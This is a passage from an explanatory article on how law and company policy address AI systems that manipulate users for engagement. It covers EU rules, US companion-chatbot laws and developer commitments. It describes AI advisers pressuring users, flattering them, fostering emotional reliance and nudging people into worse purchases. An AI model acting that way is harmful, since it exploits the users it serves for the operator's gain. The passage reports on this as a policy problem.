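The method works better for a recommender that overlooks people than for an adviser that pressures them. Members of a campaign can all promote the same book, but each chatbot conversation is private, so users may not realise that others have the same problem. A campaign also increases engagement on the platform, which may reward the company that caused the problem. People with bad intentions could use similar methods to distort what others see.

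### What the law requires and what companies promise

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Akbulut and colleagues explain that it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In a 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, the ban also applied only if the person made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Under wording like that, a record of users complying with a system wouldn't prove a breach, because a regulator would need evidence of influence and harm. An AI adviser that led millions of people into slightly worse purchases might escape the ban, even if the total loss were large.

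The EU's Digital Services Act restricts profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Online platforms may not use profiling to target adverts at children, or use sensitive data such as religion or health to target anyone. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Users have to choose this version to avoid personalisation, and the platform can still learn from everyone's pooled behaviour.

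The European Commission consulted the public in 2025 on a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It won't bind companies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

In the United States, New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people in certain circumstances that they are talking to a machine. California also requires operators to regularly remind users they know to be children to take a break. These rules address some of the most serious risks of heavy use, but they don't regulate what companies reward in training.

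Developers' own commitments cover more of the problem but are easier to change. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or encourage emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model not to try to increase engagement, and to judge reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. That standard is close to welfare as defined here. Neither document discloses how much weight, if any, the company gives to users' ratings or return visits in training.
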